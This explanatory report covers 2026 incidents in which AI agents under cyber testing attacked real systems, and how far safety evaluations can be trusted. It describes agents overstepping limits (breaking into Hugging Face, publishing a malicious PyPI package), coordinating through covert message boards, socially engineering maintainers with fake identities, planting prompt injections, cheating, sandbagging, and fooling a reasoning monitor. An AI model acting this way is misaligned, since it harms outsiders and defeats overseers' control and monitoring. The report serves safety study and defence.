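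In November, Anthropic also published figures on how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mythos 5 came out only five months before Mythos 5.2, so the improvement was rapid. The difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much.

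The 3.1% is much lower than the rates for reaching outside the sandbox, probably because Anthropic counts looking beyond the sandbox separately from using what is there. An agent may discover that it can open a file outside the sandbox and then leave it alone. The higher rates still matter because they show how often the agent's own judgement is the only thing preventing misuse.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani then tried to keep the models inside the sandbox by describing it and its rules to them, giving them a way to report weaknesses, and using a system that checks actions before they run. Such measures cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. AISI got a similar drop by rewording its instructions, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

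A vague rule may be less useful. Irregular warns that telling an agent to be creative "but not malicious" isn't a reliable fix, because the agent still has to decide what counts as malicious. The shipping company would do better to tell its agent not to access any supplier's computer, and to block connections to those computers in case the agent ignores the instruction.

### Better values or better recognition of tests?

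Astra's scores could have improved because it is more inclined to respect limits, because it is better at noticing tests and behaves well when it does, or for both reasons. The second explanation is worrying because a model that is careful only when it thinks it is being tested could be much less careful with a customer's network.

The replay of internal tasks gives some evidence that Astra's improvement comes from better values. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test more often than Sol's did, so OpenAI repeated the comparison on only the tasks where neither model mentioned one. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. If suspicion of being tested had produced most of the improvement, the gap should have shrunk. But the check can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning.

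The honeypot test also gives some evidence that noticing a trap doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Sol reasoned about how the honeypot had been built, and attacked it in more than half of its runs. OpenAI found that Astra's remarks about being tested were mostly about whether its assigned task was deliberately impossible. That suspicion might still have improved Astra's score, because an agent that believes a task is impossible has a reason to give up before trying anything drastic.

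Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure that nobody real would be harmed, the 12% figure overstates the danger outside the laboratory. But it could still do real harm if it mistook a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation while a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet.

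So readers can't tell from a model's awareness of tests alone whether a score is too high or too low. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the system card for Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic measured how often the model recognised a test, but gave little or no estimate of how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction. It is also unclear how much test awareness affected the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox figures. It would be useful to compare how the same model responds to the same temptation with and without signs of a test.

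Broad safety tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic found that a deliberately misaligned model could look largely normal on them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Its dangerous behaviour might appear only under particular incentives. Astra could likewise be careful in nearly all office work and still attack an outsider when a difficult hacking task gives it an opportunity.

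On the published evidence, better values (or at least better habits) probably account for some of Astra's improvement over Sol. The replay used tasks that staff had set for their own purposes, and the improvement remained after OpenAI removed the cases with visible suspicion. The evidence that values or habits explain the zeros in the planted tests is weaker, because those tests are easier to recognise as tests. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on how much Astra's belief that its targets were simulated had influenced its attacks in the supply-chain test.

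## What has gone wrong during the tests themselves?

During 2026, AI agents under test attacked real organisations and people. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Models from four developers entered outside systems because Irregular had mistakenly left its hacking exercises connected to the internet. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and some of them used it to try to trick strangers into accepting malicious code.

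Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all concluded that the agents were trying to finish their assigned exercises. The developers' cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in capability tests, so there was little to stop an agent that made a bad decision.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) says the agents had no direct access to the internet. They could install software packages only through an internal service that fetched the packages.

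According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and began reaching the public internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the ExploitGym tasks and went looking for them. They found users' login credentials that were already exposed online, used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and by 13 July had administrator-level control over part of its infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

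The research model did most of this, but Sol took part. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

The agents also worked together, which OpenAI had not planned for. They used the package service to leave notes for one another, and the notes grew into a message board where agents in separate runs shared credentials, tools and results. An agent starting a new run could therefore pick up what earlier agents had stolen, although testers normally treat each run as a separate attempt.

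Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security team stopped it and announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents misusing access inside the company's network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the breach. By then, 12 days had passed since agents first got online.

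Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. Commercial models wrongly refused to help with the investigation because their guardrails couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events.

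The damage beyond Hugging Face was smaller. The agents used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read information. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, although agents gained administrator access to parts of its research infrastructure.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. It also shut down the research model and locked away the saved copies.

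Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira thought it was mapping out what it could do, and doing so fairly cautiously. This fits OpenAI's finding that the agents were looking for test answers. But they stole credentials and private code to get them, and OpenAI classes the behaviour as misaligned.

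### The warnings OpenAI missed

The July break-in had a long build-up. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open, though OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. A few days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had got online, and around that time an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

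A month later, agents working on ExploitGym took control of the package service itself. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious scanning on 27 June, and responders traced it to the test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept going until the service crashed on 4 July.

OpenAI then took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and withdrew their shared login. But the leaders responsible for incident response either didn't know about the message board or didn't understand why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave notes, and it was again possible for them to reach Hugging Face.

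OpenAI had repaired the software but had not dealt with what the agents had learned to do. It had trained the research model while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. This would be expected if doing so sometimes helped them finish a task, because training rewards success.

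OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), doesn't provide enough evidence to judge how well OpenAI handled the earliest signals. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out May and the response after 19 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused more on the agents' behaviour than on the company's.

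### Exercises connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents at the end of July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that the first review had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

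All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that one outside partner built and Anthropic ran regularly before releases. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. They also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. The seven runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

In the most elaborate incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that the package stayed up for about an hour and reached 15 real systems. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

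Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to have the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task, so a working way to quit might have prevented that incident.

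Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that these attacks used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. They didn't require frontier hacking ability, so a much less capable agent with the same connection might have done similar harm.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July, it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and added clearer signs that its targets were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

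Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was allowed. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of scope would probably have helped. That is less certain for Mythos 5, which kept finding reasons to continue. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup.

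The partner was Irregular, and other developers' models also reached real systems during its exercises. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July. Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Willison (2026) also quotes a report that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, but withdrew each time it found that the company was real.

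Irregular said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That fairly describes what the models did, but it also means that a basic check of the network connection could have prevented the break-ins. Four leading developers were relying on the same company to make that check.

Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for about a month. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reported on 1 September that testing had restarted under new safeguards. Partners must now meet set requirements before running these models without cyber safeguards. METR will also investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and transcripts, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks.

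Anthropic has checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated convinced the monitor as well. Monitors therefore need to check what an agent is doing on the network, whatever reasons it gives.

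### Four days at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one and ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

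The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had given them access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. The prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

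In 112 runs, the agents stayed within the test. In the other 10, AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, presumably as a route back to the flag. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

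The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. It hid instructions for other AI systems to find, which is indirect prompt injection with the agent under test as the attacker. AISI had never seen a model use social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) against real people.

Another behaviour resembled the message board at OpenAI. One agent posted public offers to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI says Sol's agent reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. Second, Sol made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system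 had contacted it.

This sharing makes it hard to turn the counts into rates. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, but some agents had help from earlier ones, so the runs weren't independent. The same models might produce quite different figures in another set of 122 runs. The comparison still counts against Mythos 5, since the five other models never overstepped.

The agents had been overstepping since 25 July, but AISI didn't notice until the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

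AISI has found no real-world harm, although it says some actions had limited effects. People outside the institute did much to prevent harm. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it despite pressure from the fake accounts. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

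AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. It also told other affected parties, began checking past tests for similar behaviour and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

### Why this was not a sandbox escape

AISI's agents misused internet access that they had permission to use, much as an employee might use a work email account to defraud someone. This wasn't a sandbox escape, in which an agent gets past controls meant to contain it. AISI found no attempt to break out of the virtual machines or attack its own systems.

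ComplexDiscovery warns against conflating out-of-scope behaviour with escape, and the distinction matters for deciding what to fix:

| Test | Was internet access intended? | How agents reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | No, only package installation | They exploited a flaw in the package service |
| Irregular's exercises | No | A configuration error had connected them |
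| AISI's cyber ranges | Yes | They used the access AISI had provided |

OpenAI needed stronger isolation and fewer services shared between runs. Irregular needed to confirm that its isolation was in place. Stronger isolation around AISI's virtual machines would have changed nothing, because the agents used a route out that AISI had left open for them. AISI had to decide whether the agents needed that route and what to let them do with it.

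### The causes AISI names

AISI's basic explanation is persistence. The agents had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, some of which involved deceiving people, though nobody had told them to. Testers can't simply train persistence away, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle would be no use for finding flaws or for most other long tasks.

The tasks made matters worse. They were hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. OpenAI also names impossible tasks as a cause of the Hugging Face incident. But the tasks don't fully explain the problem, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

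AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, having published a finding on 21 July that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on an exercise is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it was a reason to doubt that the agents would use the internet only as intended.

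Nobody had built monitoring specifically for the test. AISI's general security system raised the alert when it detected unusual traffic, after the agents had acted. Monitoring built for the test could have checked each action against the permitted targets and blocked the first fake account.

AISI hadn't told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or manipulate people. It says such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In its later simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, overstepping almost stopped once the instructions ruled out internet access, which suggests that such instructions matter a great deal.

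It is still unclear to what extent the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI's early analysis had mixed results, and it examined the question again in October by replaying the incident.

### Realism against containment

Internet access made these tests more dangerous, but it had a sensible purpose. Real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate what an agent could do for them. When the safeguards are also off, though, testers are running the most dangerous version of a model with the least protection, on the tasks most likely to provoke an attack.

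OpenAI has measured part of this effect. The rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without that software and those instructions.

Testers make simulated companies realistic so that agents behave as they would in a real attack, but this realism also makes it harder for an agent to notice that it has entered a real company's systems. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was genuine and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Its conclusion was biased, since most of the evidence suggested the connection was real. Still, a test is badly designed if its safety depends on the agent judging this correctly.

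A test can still be informative when the agent is contained. AISI blocked internet access for Zero Energy, and the Astra models took over the network anyway. Success under tight restrictions is convincing because extra tools could only have made the attack easier, but a failure is harder to interpret because the agent might have succeeded if it had been able to look something up.

Testers can therefore start with a closed network and open it only if the agent fails and the answer matters enough. For the shipping company's agent, they might supply approved tools and copies of public documentation inside the sandbox. If the agent still needs something from outside, they can allow a connection to that one source and watch it. This takes more work than giving the agent an open connection, and it will miss some of what a resourceful attacker could do.

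### What testers have changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) says AISI could now resume most of its evaluation activity. With support from the NCSC, AISI had made the changes it promised in August, but it described them as one phase of continuing work.

Testers at AISI now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be normal for cyber ranges. Finer network controls limit what an agent can reach, and new monitoring can flag or block out-of-scope actions during each test. AISI has also promised to check that each task is correctly described and that agents can solve it by the intended route. These measures target the causes AISI identified, but it hasn't yet published evidence of how well they stop an agent that is trying to get around them.

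AISI had already begun using AI models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published on 7 July, before the incident, describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of its research platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One found a five-step way to do it that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens.

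The engineers fixed the flaw, but the exercise also raised doubts about monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one caught some of it. Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated, and experienced staff spent a lot of time sorting them. This kind of checking would not have prevented the July incident, in which no agent attacked AISI's platform. It is more relevant to the failure at OpenAI, where agents found flaws in internal software that people had overlooked.

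OpenAI similarly says the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and evaluation and now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. OpenAI has also removed the package service from its research environment and plans overlapping controls so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to let an agent out.

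The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, has turned these lessons into advice for other organisations in *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November. The advice is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI hacking ability, particularly tests with reduced safeguards or with access to credentials and networks. It doesn't cover agents in ordinary use.

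ASD advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends giving the agent as few permissions as possible and using short-lived, revocable credentials. OpenAI's agents had shared one login across many runs, which made it easier for them to build their message board. ASD also tells organisations to rehearse an emergency shutdown and make sure operators can stop a test. A rehearsal might have helped OpenAI in June, although its staff also needed to recognise that the run was worth stopping.

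Little of this is new to security professionals. ASD (2026) had recommended isolating AI agents, monitoring them continuously and using several layers of control. That advice was first published on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents began to overstep their limits. The November guidance applies the same principles to testing and warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's models, for example, were told in their prompts that they were offline when they were not.

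## How far can the test results be trusted?

A successful attack in a capability test is good evidence of ability, as long as the agent did the work itself. A failed attack is weaker evidence of inability, because the testers may not have brought out everything the agent can do. Good behaviour in a propensity test is the least reliable result, because the newest models often suspect that someone is testing their conduct and may behave better as a result.

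### What makes an agent look weaker than it is

Weak elicitation and small budgets lower capability scores. For example, no model finished AISI's 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Such limits can also lower misbehaviour scores. When AISI tested whether agents would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of space in 153 of 200 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) suggests that Opus 4.8 might have attacked more often in longer runs.

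Some behaviour also takes time to appear. Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview through a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use.

An agent could also fail on purpose, which testers call sandbagging, to stay below the capability threshold that triggers stricter safeguards. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's findings by the law firm CMS, reports that some models could sandbag when prompted but that AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag when instructed to, and that checks designed to detect sandbagging can miss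 it.

Sandbagging is a bigger worry for low scores than for high ones, because a deliberate failure can look just like a real one. It can't explain the most alarming results. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, so it had no failures that could have been deliberate.

### What makes an agent look stronger than it is

Contamination, the presence of test answers in an agent's training data, raises scores. For this reason, OpenAI tested Astra on newer flaws after its perfect score on ExploitBench. Private tasks reduce the problem, but outsiders then have to take the tester's word for how hard the tasks are.

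An agent can also find the answers during the test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for them. Any success obtained this way would have counted towards a score for exploiting flaws, unless somebody noticed how the agent had done it. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests and checked it against examples that staff had identified by hand, but it still treats the monitor's counts as a minimum.

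Testing without defenders leads to overestimates of what an agent could do to a real company, though not of the agent's skill. The setup error that gave the Astra models extra access to Zero Energy had a similar effect.

Other faults in a test can bias its results in either direction. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. This made the capability score too low, but it may also have made the model's conduct look worse than it would have on a solvable task. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage, but such behaviour still matters because customers also set impossible tasks by accident.

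### Tests that every strong model passes

When every strong model passes a test, the test is saturated and makes the models look more alike than they are. For example, with enough tokens, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's suite, but Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in ..." Armadin, a company that sells AI red-teaming, told Axios that its agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Its co-founder David Slater called these benchmarks "useless", but Armadin benefits if customers distrust free tests. "Useless" is also too strong, because a saturated test can still show when a cheaper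 or openly downloadable model has caught up with last year's best models.

Slater also said testers were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Zero Energy and OpenAI's browser test have since come closer, though neither had defenders trying to stop the agent.

A test that every model fails is just as uninformative. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both scored zero on Irregular's Elite challenges, so the results don't show which is better at attacking the hardest targets.

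### Why suspicion of a test matters most for conduct

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes finding out whether a model will misbehave as a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. A large part of the difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Realising this doesn't give an agent the ability to write an exploit, but it can easily lead the agent to leave alone a server it would otherwise attack.

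OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, testers can treat the result much like a contaminated one. Even if the model hasn't seen the answers, it can often guess which behaviour will get a good mark.

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one of its six test environments, the model had to label data for simulated research into the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

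Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the "max" reasoning setting and 41.1% at "xhigh", compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest restricted model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

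A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, always writes down its suspicions, and is suspicious in a share *a* of samples. If it misbehaves at a rate *r* when it suspects nothing, testers will measure:

measured rate = *r* × (1 − *a*)

Dividing the measured rate by 1 − *a* therefore gives the rate without suspicion:

| Test | Samples with voiced suspicion | Rate without suspicion, compared with measured rate |
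|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra | 9.6% | 1.1 times |
| Apollo, Astra at "xhigh" | 41.1% | 1.7 times |
| Apollo, Astra at "max" | 50.6% | 2.0 times |
| AISI, pre-release Mythos 5.2 | 96% | 25 times |

On these assumptions, suspicion barely affects OpenAI's replay of ordinary staff tasks, which is another reason to give that test more weight than the ones with planted temptations. For Mythos 5.2, only one sample in 25 is left as evidence of what the model does when it suspects nothing.

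The assumptions could easily be wrong. A model may have suspicions it doesn't write down, so the true rate could be higher than the table implies. The most tempting situations may also look the most like tests, so the samples in which the model wasn't suspicious could be less tempting than usual. If Astra was suspicious in about half of the labelling runs, correcting for written suspicion would only double its rate, which would still be far below Sol's. Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion makes more sense if much of the suspicion is unwritten.

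Suspicion of being tested can also make a model's results look worse, because a model that thinks nobody around it is real may act recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 seems to have made this mistake when it attacked an open-source project during AISI's July tests.

### Did Mythos 5 think it was all simulated?

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real".

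In October, AISI published the results of replaying the incident. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed. In separate runs, they asked the agent directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

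After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run.

An explicit rule had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the agent not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, although developers would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where the agent might take more notice of it. OpenAI reported in September that clear limits also sharply reduced attacks in AISI's test of Astra.

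These results greatly weaken the defence that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought everything was simulated. If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. The agent may still have believed what it wrote, but it seems to have adopted that belief because it suited the plan.

Mythos 5's arguments support this reading. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of simulation, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a fake environment, although 2026 was the current year. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an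 unlikely explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks. They had no detailed information about Anthropic's training, so that cause is a hypothesis.

The replay was itself a simulation, so Mythos 5 might have seen through it and correctly ignored the clarifications. That seems unlikely to explain most of the result. In AISI's wider set of simulated exercises, the model stated that its tools' results were fabricated in fewer than 10% of samples. The original attack also took place on the real internet. (The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the replay because it suspected a simulation too often.)

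Answers and actions also disagreed in models other than Mythos 5. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and Sol frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the contradiction was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Even so, a company can't rely on asking an agent what it would do. The shipping company's agent might correctly say that attacking a supplier is unacceptable and then attack one during a difficult task.

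Anthropic published its own assessment the same day and called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, also reports that the company considered the conduct severe overreach. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the more forgiving explanation, so its judgement carries some weight.

### Are the newer models better behaved?

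To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, AISI's researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. Each agent started with a summary of failed attempts and had the opportunity to attack somebody outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it stopped short:

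| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
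| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, scored zero, but Opus 5.5 stopped mainly because it thought the attack was wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because the attack looked too difficult. GPT-5.5's zero is therefore poor evidence of restraint, since a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol in these exercises, although OpenAI found it to be the more restrained of the two. Its 32% attack rate is also well above the 12% that AISI reported in OpenAI's system card, which shows how much such rates can vary between versions of a test. But in 89% of samples, Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. It may have attacked because it had correctly inferred that nobody real was involved. The comparison therefore doesn't establish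 that Astra is more dangerous than Sol on a real network, but it is evidence against assuming that Astra is safer everywhere.

The later Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of samples, so suspicion of a test probably did little to lower its 60% attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether Anthropic's training improved the later models' conduct or their ability to recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

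Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic's newer models might have learned to respect limits and to notice tests during the same months. A low attack rate from a model that is highly suspicious of being tested is compatible with real improvement, but it isn't enough to measure the size of that improvement.

Misbehaviour is easier to interpret, even when the model says its surroundings are fake. AISI's researchers recommend treating it as important evidence of an alignment failure, because models also mistake real settings for fake ones. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 0.76% of the original staff tasks that it later replayed, although the work was real. At that rate, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would have about 76 in which an agent suspected a test. Most would presumably end harmlessly, but an agent that takes more risks when it thinks nothing is real could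 do damage in others.

Nearly all of these awareness figures depend on what models write in their reasoning, and developers report that it is becoming harder to tell a model's intentions from that reasoning. The published rates at which models suspect they are being tested are therefore better read as minimums.

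## Who carries out the tests, and what access do they get?

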